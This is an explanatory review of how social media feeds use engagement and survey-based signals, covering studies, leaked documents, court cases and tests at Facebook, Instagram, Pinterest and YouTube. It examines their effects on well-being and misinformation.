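In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but they hadn't engaged more with reliable sources while scrolling.

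Twenty participants went on to an interview. Each chose one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative, and described the values that should guide that person's feed. They then selected from 15 real Facebook posts and put their selections in order. The researchers compared each result with a ranking of the same 15 posts by the engagement they had received.

Participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random feeds did, by about 0.67 standard deviations. If their values had nothing to do with popularity, both kinds of feed should have resembled it about equally, so participants were pushing popular posts down.

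This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers deliberately excluded four people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with. They also included both reliable and unreliable sources in the pool, and a different pool might have given a different result. The engagement ranking was the same for everyone, so it measured what was popular on Facebook rather than what a particular person would click.

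The curated feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, and Kim and colleagues suggest that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. But their participants were choosing for somebody else, and people may pick a balanced mix of news for others that they wouldn't choose for themselves. The Twitter users judged tweets from their own timelines and favoured their own side, and their judgments are probably the better guide to how a real feed would turn out.

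### Whether to believe the answers

The general objection to surveys is that people describe the reader they would like to be, or give the answer they think the researcher wants. For this reason, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say.

The order of the questions in the Twitter survey may have made this worse. Participants rated the anger in a political tweet and their own anger, and in most cases considered whether the tweet was hostile, before they said whether they wanted to see it. People scrolling through Twitter don't go through these steps first. The young adults' answers look aspirational too. Eleven of the 20 mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value for the ideal feed and only five mentioned entertainment, whereas 49% of the Twitter participants gave entertainment as their main reason for using the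 site.

The Twitter users seem to have been fairly candid, at least about politics. People trying to look good would presumably have turned down tweets attacking their political opponents, but the users kept these at almost the same rate as the engagement ranking did. Kim and colleagues had participants curate for a fictional user, partly to reduce the pressure to look good, but this made it harder to learn what people want for themselves.

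People can also answer sincerely and still not get the feed they want. Two of the young adults wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up with feeds much like those ranked by engagement.

The stated-preference timeline was also only a simulation that no user scrolled through. The researchers had each user's actual answer about every tweet. A platform would have to rely mostly on weak predictions, so its survey-ranked feed would follow users' wishes much less closely. However, a platform could choose from thousands of posts instead of 18, and these might include civil posts from the other political side that users would welcome. Such posts were scarce in the study's pool, half of which was chosen by engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall.

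No one measured whether users would stay, either. A satisfying feed might bring people back more often, and live tests of survey models at YouTube and Facebook offer some evidence on this. In the basic model of Kleinberg and colleagues, though, users visit whenever the expected net value is above zero, however small. In this model, a company that cut moreishness from 0.9 to 0 would raise the value of each visit from 1 to 10, but it would lose nearly half of its views and gain no extra visits.

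## Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions and other changes made for well-being

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site's main feed, then called the News Feed, would show more posts from friends and family and less material from publishers. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. He said the change would be good for users' well-being, because research had found that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with one another. According to Vice, some of that research was Facebook's own. Facebook called its new measure of success Meaningful Social Interactions, or MSI.

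*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described a second motive, using internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and employees feared that users might eventually leave. The teams that studied the decline never fully explained it, but they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the cause.

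The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee argued that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But a company has to ask people how they feel to find out whether their well-being has improved. It can measure interaction by counting comments, and Facebook built its ranking around that count.

### What the 50 million hours covered

At the end of that month, Facebook published its results for the last quarter of 2017, and Zuckerberg said that recent changes had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. According to StatementDog's transcript of the investor call, this figure covered an update to video recommendations and "other quality changes" during that quarter, so it doesn't measure the effect of MSI. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* also dates the reduction to before the News Feed announcement.

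The loss was about 5% of all time spent on Facebook, or a little over two minutes a day for each daily user, SiliconANGLE (2018) reported. Facebook also lost daily users in the United States and Canada for the first time that quarter, according to Reuters.

### How Facebook scored an interaction

Facebook's staff devised the scoring in just over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that had given some posts a few more likes or comments than usual to predict how many original posts people would go on to write, so the points partly reflected what would get people to post again.

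| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that an RSVP earned 30 points. A comment counted as significant, and earned 30 points, if it contained at least five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If interactions between friends counted in full, a significant comment from a stranger, even an insult, was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends.

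The multipliers followed from the survey's main finding that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Other answers seem to have had less influence. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still gave a reshare five times the points of a like, or 30 times if the sharer added enough text.

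Facebook used stated preferences once, to help set the weights for MSI, which counted behavior from then on. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the documents don't mention asking people about the content of their posts or comments.

MSI also became a goal for the News Feed team and a condition for launching other changes. This gave it more influence than a new term in the ranking formula would have had, because employees who wanted to fix its side effects had to show that their fixes wouldn't lower MSI.

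### Use, satisfaction and well-being after the change

MSI worked for about a year as a way to revive activity. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, though time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites a 2019 research note that found people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both findings can be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

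The benefit of MSI varied by country. By April 2018, the focus on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

The effects on how people felt were much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 holdout test, MSI ranking raised the number of people choosing the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If 30% of users had chosen that level without MSI, 30.15% would have chosen it with MSI. The effects measured later on satisfaction with the News Feed, and on whether it showed people important to the user, were barely significant or not significant.

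Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people that year to compare users of the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. If half the respondents were in each group, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any improvement was probably smaller than that.

Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. This is consistent with the small gain in satisfaction, because a holdout experiment compares two groups at the same time and misses any change that affects both, such as publishers posting angrier material.

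### Outrage, publishers and political parties

Publishers reported such a change. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while his company's news videos and articles about animals did poorly. His example was a post about things white people are "guilty of saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

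Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But a Facebook researcher then found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same pattern appeared for 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit it in ways that harmed their audience. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, because a shocking story can produce both.

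In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

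These accounts come from the parties themselves, which have reasons to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning. Spain was also in a conflict over Catalan independence, and a Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, and it follows from the point values, since an attack that starts an argument can collect many 30-point comments.

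### How Facebook changed the ranking of political and health posts

Facebook's researchers traced much of the problem to reshares, where they found a disproportionate amount of misinformation and violent content. The ranking gave a post extra credit if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this credit for political and health posts, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content.

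Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these issues, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Later that year, Facebook also cut the value of an "angry" reaction from 1.5 points to zero and stopped counting deleted and single-character comments. Staff had considered 0.5 points for "angry" and discussed with the communications department which value would be easier to defend in public.

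The larger change came in 2021, after Facebook was criticized for its role in the attack on the US Capitol and users said in surveys that they wanted less politics. Facebook first announced tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. It then stopped using those predictions to raise political posts, as Cunningham and colleagues report from an internal document. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the ranking, said the disadvantages of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits. Two other platforms at the workshop also modified their ranking for political and health content.

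This amounts to setting the weights on predicted comments and shares to zero for political posts in the weighted sum that orders a feed. It changes which political posts rank highest. Unless the company compensates elsewhere, it also lowers political posts as a group, because other posts still get points for predicted comments and shares.

Meta partly reversed course in January 2025, when Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that it would phase political content back into Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Facebook would treat political posts from people and Pages a user follows more like other posts, and rank them by signals such as what the user likes and views. Meta would also recommend more political content to people whose behavior suggested they wanted it. Kaplan's examples of signals didn't include comments or shares, so these may not have regained their old weight. Still,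 the ranking of political posts again depended more on each user's predicted engagement.

### Hidden like counts

Meta also tried to improve well-being by changing what people see beside each post. In a project called Daisy, Instagram and Facebook hid the number of likes on other people's posts, while users could still see the count on their own. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a draft discussion paper from Harvard, reports the results from leaked documents, including a survey of about 2,700 younger Instagram users in each group. The table gives their average answers after seven weeks, on a five-point scale.

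| Question about the past week | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with others'? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about your number of likes? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How connected did you feel to other people? | 3.28 | 3.24 |

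Meta's researchers gave effect sizes only for the first three differences, presumably because the others weren't significant. The drop in comparing likes was about 0.14 standard deviations. A separate internal summary of the project, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. The survey in the table had about 2,700 people per group, so it could have missed an effect on well-being of up to about 0.08 standard deviations. This makes it weaker evidence of no effect than the null result for MSI.

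On Instagram, hiding like counts reduced revenue by about 1%, comments by 2.1% and likes by 1.2%. Time spent fell by 0.3% and daily users by 0.09%. Some people missed the counts because they had used them to decide which posts were worth reading.

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram and dropping it on Facebook. They described the Instagram launch as a judgment call and cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, the press and academics. Instagram planned to release the feature in March 2020 but delayed it, and the team considered blocking it for missing commercial targets. It arrived in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on.

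According to a 2021 internal document that became public in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to opt in. Almost fifty times as many, 35%, left the counts hidden when that was the default. But the other 65% went into their settings to bring the counts back, which is remarkable given how few users normally change a setting. Most people seem to have wanted the counts, and the default mainly affected the large minority who would have accepted either version.

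### What the 2025 and 2026 court cases added

Lawsuits over harm to young users have since produced more internal evidence. During a federal trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, conceded that a feature reminding people to take a break had helped less than hoped. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* reports that only 1.8% of teenagers used it. Meta had told the public that more than 90% of the people who turned it on kept it on, but that figure did not measure how many people turned it on. In a separate case, school districts allege that Meta designed safety tools for teenagers in ways that ensured few would use them, according to TechSpot.

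Other documents suggest that well-being staff wanted to do more than hide counts. Egypt Independent reported during an earlier trial in Los Angeles that Meta's researchers hoped to identify and change features that made it hard for people to control their use, including like notifications, video autoplay and endless scrolling. In March 2026 the jury in that trial found Meta and YouTube negligent, and CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that both companies planned to appeal.

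The Oakland trial ended early when Meta settled with 48 states for up to $18 billion. A judge approved the agreement with 29 of them on 26 August, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta must hide like and reaction counts from users under 18. The California Attorney General describes this as a ban, but Daily Journal reports that a parent can lift it. Because teenagers can't change the setting themselves, far more than 35% will probably keep the counts hidden. Meta's own tests suggest that they will compare likes somewhat less often but won't feel noticeably better overall.

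The settlement does less about ranking. According to the privacy group EPIC, teenagers can choose a chronological feed that isn't personalized, and parents can make it the default. Otherwise, the ranked feed stays. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, told reporters that he wanted Meta to address what it recommends to teenagers. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he compared the new two-hour daily limit to two hours a day of alcohol or cigarettes.

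### Why general well-being rarely moves

Ranking tests rarely move well-being by even 0.05 standard deviations, partly because well-being depends on health, money, family and much else that a feed can't alter. Most tests also compare two versions of the same app, so both groups keep their friends and habits and see mostly the same posts.

Averaging also hides large effects on a few people. Suppose 6% of users experience bullying in a given week, and it lowers their well-being by 0.3 standard deviations. A ranking change that halves the bullying spares 3% of users, so average well-being rises by 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009 standard deviations. By the usual rules of thumb, a test would need about 194,000 answers in each group to detect this rise, but only about 750 to detect the fall in bullying from 6% to 3%.

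Companies learn more from asking about specific experiences. Meta's regular TRIPS survey asked users of Facebook and Instagram whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. The answers can reveal harm that automated classifiers miss, because whether a message feels like harassment can depend on the relationship between the people involved. Surveys can also measure how bad an experience was. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but not how common it was.

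One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but found it hard to improve teenagers' general well-being. Participants also suggested asking people about their most recent session, which is broader than asking about a single post but more closely tied to the feed than asking about life as a whole.

The drawback of a narrow score is that a company can improve it without making anyone's life better. If it gives more weight to a classifier that demotes nudity, fewer people will report seeing nudity, whether or not it had bothered them. It therefore matters a lot who picks the questions. Béjar's main criticism of the 2026 settlement was that it lets Meta define harm.

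A platform could have a substantial influence on well-being even if ranking tests find only small effects. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram. After a week, they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others, according to court filings summarized in Particle.news' *Unredacted Filings Allege Meta Shelved Study Showing Mental Health Gains*. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Meta ended the research because of this result. Meta says it stopped a flawed pilot study, and it maintains that its research shows no clear link between teenagers' social media use and poor well-being, as The Jerusalem Post reported during the Oakland trial. Participants knew they had quit, and may have reported feeling better partly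 because they expected to. Still, quitting is a far larger change than a new ranking formula, so it could plausibly have an effect where ranking changes do not.

### Pinterest's claims about emotional well-being

Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas, has made well-being part of its public identity. Its chief executive, Bill Ready, says social media became toxic when companies tuned their systems to maximize viewing time, because people look longer at whatever upsets them. He claims that Pinterest instead favors what users consciously choose to see again (Fortune, 2025). In a statement of its approach, Pinterest says, for example, that saving an idea counts for more than a passing look.

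Pinterest still ranks by a form of engagement, but it chose a more deliberate one, saves, much as Facebook valued long comments above likes. Saves seem better suited to improving well-being, because people can comment to argue but rarely save a picture for that reason. However, companies already expect actions like saving to predict retention, so ranking by saves could help the business whether or not it improves users' well-being.

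In 2023, Pinterest published a *Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals* with the University of California, Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, a group of people with platform safety experience. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, the guide recommends surveys and independent assessments of quality. It also advises companies on how to "tune for emotional well-being". Net Influencer reports that this advice is based on the finding that ranking changes often affect what people report seeing, which is evidence about exposure. The 2024 workshop paper, which has a Pinterest data scientist among its authors, makes the same point but concludes that general well-being seldom changes.

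Pinterest's published work on its own rankings measures things other than well-being. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) tested a more balanced mix of skin tones in suggested content across six countries. Engagement with previously underrepresented content rose by 15%, and overall activity on the site didn't change. This shows that a company can pursue a goal other than engagement with little loss of engagement, but the goal here was representation. An engineering post by Kapil, Giemza and colleagues explains how Pinterest uses surveys in its recommendations. According to TheNote's summary, the company asked users to rate images and trained a model to predict the images' visual quality, but a beautiful image can still make someone feel worse about their home or body.

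Fast Company reported a poll in which 51% of respondents, and 60% of those in Generation Z, considered Pinterest more positive than other social media apps. People go there for recipes, clothes and furniture and have little reason to argue with strangers, so Pinterest might seem more positive under almost any ranking.

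## Facebook's "worth your time" and "good for the world" surveys

Facebook also ran surveys about individual posts. These began before the survey behind Meaningful Social Interactions, and Facebook eventually added a separate term for their answers to its ranking formula.

### From feed-quality panels to predicted answers

In 2015 Facebook was surveying tens of thousands of people a day. Some of them saw two posts that could have appeared in their feeds and picked the one they would rather see. Tas and Chiraphadhanakul explain in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* that staff compared each choice with how the system would have ranked the two posts. If people picked the post the system ranked lower, staff knew the ranking needed work.

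Facebook then used the method to change how it ranked viral posts. Hoaxes were a particular problem because they drew comments and reshares, which the ranking system counted as signs of interest. If a significant number of people preferred another post to the viral one, Facebook could rank the viral one lower. A post that reaches millions can get enough survey answers for a reliable average, so Facebook didn't need to predict individual tastes. The drawback is that a post has to spread widely before the company can ask about it.

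The following year, the surveys led Facebook to add predicted reading time to its ranking formula, meaning how long each user would likely read an article after clicking on it. Blank and Xu, in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing*, report that people wanted to see some posts they would never like or comment on, such as an article about a serious event or sad news from a friend. Facebook ignored loading time and counted reading time only within a threshold, so that long articles wouldn't gain an advantage. Reading time is still a form of engagement, and Facebook did not put the survey answers themselves into the formula.

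In 2019, Facebook started asking users, "Is this post worth your time?" In May it began ranking links higher if it predicted the user would find them worthwhile, and in August it did the same for photos and videos. According to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019), the company looked for patterns in the answers and combined these patterns with the type of post, who it came from and the engagement it had received.

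Facebook also asked users to list their closest friends and say how much they cared about particular Pages and groups. It then looked for behavior that correlated with the answers. Close friends tended to appear in the same photos, check in at the same places and react to the same posts. For Pages and groups, the company considered how long someone had followed or belonged to them, how often that person engaged with them and how often the Page or group posted.

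Most of these predictors are records of behavior, but a survey model can still correct an engagement formula. If people often comment on posts that they later call a waste of time, the model will give comments less weight. However, a model that relied only on the three predictors Facebook named would be poor at distinguishing a true story from a false one when both were links from similar Pages with similar engagement.

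Facebook intended the 2019 changes to affect the order of posts from friends and Pages, not how much people saw from each. A worthwhile article would therefore mostly displace another article, leaving the balance between news and personal posts as Meaningful Social Interactions had set it.

In July 2020 Facebook began combining surveys with records of hiding and reporting to predict which posts a person would not want to see, even if the posts broke no rules. In spring 2021 it announced a wider set of tests, which Gupta describes in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. Facebook would ask people which posts they found inspirational, such as a photo of a national park, and move similar posts up. It would ask whether they wanted more or less about subjects such as cooking, sports or politics. It would also study posts with many angry reactions, because users had complained about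 seeing too much political content.

Gupta argued for surveys on the grounds that people answer them largely outside their immediate reaction to a post. She also announced a more prominent X in the corner of each post, which users could tap to hide the post and see fewer like it. Facebook had fully launched the button by 13 September 2021.

### Tests on political posts and on hiding

In 2020 Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12% during a 15-day test, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They don't report how the change affected time spent or visits, so its effect on Facebook's business is unclear.

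The source is probably a leaked document titled "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe it as the announcement of a ranking experiment. The document's title suggests that the model predicted people's answers mainly from engagement. If so, Facebook reduced misinformation by learning which patterns of engagement went with posts people valued, without a model that could judge whether a post was true.

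The 12% is a relative reduction. If misinformation had made up 3% of what someone saw, it would have fallen to about 2.6%. UTS reports that most users in the 2020 election research rarely saw untrustworthy sources, so most people would hardly have noticed the difference. The minority who saw a lot of misinformation had more to gain, but the 12% is an average and doesn't show whether their feeds improved by as much.

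Facebook tested another model using the posts people hid or otherwise rejected. Such feedback is scarce. Users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, or roughly one for every 200. The company trained a model on this feedback to estimate the probability that a user would dislike a post, and included the estimate in ranking. The share or level of favorable answers then rose on several survey questions compared with a control group:

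| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of inflammatory viral content | −8% to −10% |

Cunningham and colleagues date the document to 2022, but the test probably took place earlier. Journalists obtained the leaked collection in the fall of 2021, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, and Gizmodo began publishing it in 2022.

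The survey gains are small. If half of the control group had called a post worth their time, a 3.3% increase would bring the figure to just under 52%. The gains are still useful evidence because Facebook trained the model on whether people hid posts and checked it against their survey answers. A model trained on "worth your time" answers should raise those answers almost automatically, as the stated-preference timeline did in the Twitter audit.

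Hiding is also easier to manipulate than a random survey. People sometimes hide or report posts to hurt an opponent, and a group can do so in large numbers. Facebook also tested looking for accounts and Pages whose posts drew negative reactions from a diverse set of users. This signal is harder for like-minded opponents to manipulate, because even a large number of their complaints adds little diversity. The test improved answers to "is this high quality" by more than 2%.

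### The "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook also asked users in 2020 whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world", which alarmed some employees. An internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues quote found that this was especially true of the top 1% to 2% of posts by reach.

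Some of this may reflect who sees such posts. A post that stays among friends mostly reaches people who like its author, while a viral post also reaches people who disagree with it. The finding therefore doesn't prove that the ranking selected worse posts, though it fits other evidence that posts with high predicted engagement tend to be lower quality.

Facebook's engineers and data scientists trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world. They named the project "P(Bad for the World)" (P stands for probability). In the first experiment, the system ranked these posts lower. Users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of visits, called sessions, as a measure of retention.

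The team wrote in an internal summary that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a second version that demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first had, but it did not reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved it.

An example suggests why the weaker penalty reduced engagement less. Suppose a harmless post has a ranking score of 0.60, based on predicted engagement, and three posts that users would call bad for the world score higher. The table shows what happens to those three posts under a strong and a weak penalty.

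| Original score | After a 50% cut | After a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The strong penalty puts all three posts below the harmless one. The weak penalty moves only the last, and replacing that post with the harmless one loses 0.05 of predicted engagement, compared with 0.40 for replacing the first. Applying a weak penalty to more posts therefore produces many swaps that each lose little predicted engagement. But the most engaging posts stay at the top, and these are likely to include the high-reach posts that had worried employees.

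Roose and colleagues give no figures for either experiment, so their account doesn't show whether Facebook rejected the strong version over a large loss or a trivial one. They also don't say how long the tests ran. Like Facebook's clickbait penalties, a penalty that reduced sessions at first could in principle make up the loss later, and a short test would miss the recovery. The loss could also continue, particularly if the model had demoted posts that people strongly disapproved of but came back to argue about.

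Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the newspaper that the company never changed News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to reporters had no authority over such decisions. His statement is compatible with the summary, since a fall in sessions can be decisive even when a company weighs other considerations. The people who wrote the summary said the fall had made them try another approach.

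Such changes faced obstacles besides commercial cost. Facebook had also built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rules but provoke many hateful comments. It used the classifier to demote posts only in groups, after policy staff determined that applying it to Pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers, according to two people familiar with the discussions. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, disputed this. He said publishers could be punished unfairly for their followers' comments, and attackers could reduce a Page's reach by filling it with abuse.

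### The boost for trusted news after the 2020 election

In the days after the November 2020 election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were going viral. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", or N.E.Q., a secret score Facebook gave publishers based on signals about the quality of their journalism. The score normally had little effect on people's feeds. Zuckerberg agreed to increase its weight as one of the company's "break-glass" measures.

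Employees said the change made large mainstream publishers, including CNN, NPR and the New York Times, much more visible, and made highly partisan Pages, such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left, less visible. Roose and colleagues write for the New York Times, one of the publishers that benefited. They give no figures for the increase and don't report how the change affected the amount people used Facebook.

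Facebook itself decided which publishers deserved the boost, rather than relying on what users said as the "bad for the world" model did, and it applied the same scores to every user. The boost was quick to introduce because the scores already existed and the company only had to change a weight. It also gave publishers and politicians a reason to contest Facebook's judgment, which they couldn't inspect.

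Some employees wanted to keep the change and asked at a staff meeting the week after the election whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that Facebook had never planned to make the measures permanent. John Hegeman, who oversaw News Feed, said the company might reverse them but would study the results.

It isn't clear when Facebook ended this boost. Bagchi and colleagues found that exposure to untrustworthy outlets stayed reduced until 8 March 2021, which gives a rough end date for the emergency measures as a group. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents that news then became less prominent on Facebook. A score that orders publishers by quality has less effect when people see less news.

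### How wording changes the result

"Worth your time" concerns the reader's own benefit, while "good for the world" prompts the reader to consider other people. A user might enjoy a cruel joke but consider it harmful, or skip a charity appeal but approve of it. Participants at the workshop had often found significant differences between answers to such questions, and also when respondents were asked whether a post made them angry or whether it would make people angry. Researchers have long used indirect questions of this kind because people may be reluctant to admit something about themselves.

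Workshop participants considered "worth your time" a low bar. A mildly pleasant post and one that someone would remember for years can both pass it, so the answers don't separate them well. A low bar also weakens the ranking term, because predictions vary less when most people answer yes. At the typical correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the predictions falls from about 0.10 when half of people answer yes to about 0.06 when 90% do. The company then needs a weight roughly 1.7 times as large to have the same effect on the order of posts.

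A low bar also lets misinformation through. Someone who believes an invented story about discarded ballots has good reason to call it worth their time, and may think reading it is a public service. The 2020 test is consistent with this. Adding the predicted answers reduced views of misinformation by only 12%, though the predictions must have counted against it on average. Giving the predictions more weight might have reduced those views further, at the risk of demoting accurate political posts that people found dull.

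The "good for the world" question makes it easier for people to object to a post they enjoyed, but it is also ambiguous. People may judge the event instead of the report, and mark down an accurate article about a war because war is bad. They may also use the question to vote against their political opponents. The Twitter users in the 2023 audit objected much more to attacks on their own side than to attacks on the other, and Facebook's wording would not stop people from answering the same way.

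Platforms sometimes reword a survey question until the answers match their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. According to an internal document from 2020, Facebook meant the question to support models for demoting unwanted content.

A platform that wants to measure quality needs a question that people understand and answer consistently, and checking the answers against known examples is a reasonable and common way to find one. In 2019 Facebook asked users in 20 countries whether a comment was of high or low quality. Comments that scored well contained less bullying and were more likely to get a "love" reaction, and models trained on the answers reportedly worked well in languages other than English. Such a question could be very useful to a company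 with few trained raters in many of those languages.

Survey answers are not independent support for a company's judgment if the company chose the question because its answers agreed with that judgment. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can search for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Suppose staff try 20 wordings and keep the one whose answers agree best with their misinformation score. They can then truthfully announce that users dislike the posts the company demotes, even though the other 19 wordings might have given less convenient results. To make the claim convincing, the company would have to publish the rejected wordings too, or choose the question before comparing its answers with the scores.

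### What Meta says it still uses

Meta's description of how Feed works lists a model that predicts how likely a user is to find a post worth their time. Meta divides its most frequently used models into three groups by how well they identify valuable posts. The "worth your time" model is in the second group, along with models that predict how likely the user is to like or comment on the post. The first group, which Meta tends to use most, consists largely of models that predict engagement, such as clicks, shares and viewing time.

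The second group also includes the probability that someone will find a news article informative. Meta still uses predicted hides and reports, whether or not it kept the model from the leaked test. Users can also press "Show more" or "Show less", which temporarily changes the score of that post and similar ones.

Meta lists no prediction for whether a post is inspirational or good for the world. It may have dropped both, but the omission doesn't prove that, because the company describes only the models it uses most often. It also reveals less about how it detects problematic posts, to make the system harder to evade, and a "bad for the world" penalty would probably be part of that detection.

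The description is undated, and parts of it may be obsolete. It includes fact-checkers' verdicts among the signals, but in January 2025 Meta told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation, according to sources and an internal document cited in Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. If Meta kept the survey model after that change, predicted "worth your time" answers may be one of the few remaining ranking factors that push false posts down in the United States. The 12% reduction from 2020 is a poor guide to how well these predictions would work alone, because Facebook tested them while its misinformation penalties were still in place. Meta's list also covers only posts from friends, Pages and Groups, and the company has since developed separate survey models for recommended videos.

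## Survey models for video at YouTube and Facebook Reels

Before YouTube turned to surveys, it switched its measure of engagement from clicks to watch time. Until 2012, its search results and suggested videos favored whatever people clicked on, which gave uploaders good reason to use misleading or suggestive thumbnails. In March of that year, it began suggesting the videos it expected to add most to the time a person spent watching. It later extended this to search, and reported that people in its tests clicked less and watched more.

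Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, later wrote on YouTube's blog that views dropped by 20% immediately after the change. Cunningham and colleagues cite his report that retention rose in the long term, but give no figure. YouTube (2012) told creators that the focus on watch time gave them more revenue opportunities.

Watch time is also flawed, because a company that maximizes it would count hours as a success even when the viewer could have spent them better. Goodrow admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

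### Star ratings and the demotion of tabloid videos

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It uses the answers to measure "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable, and a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. A 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describes a neural network that predicts both engagement and "satisfaction objectives", including survey answers. The system uses both kinds of prediction to rank videos. Watch time alone couldn't identify a video that people finish and then give two stars.

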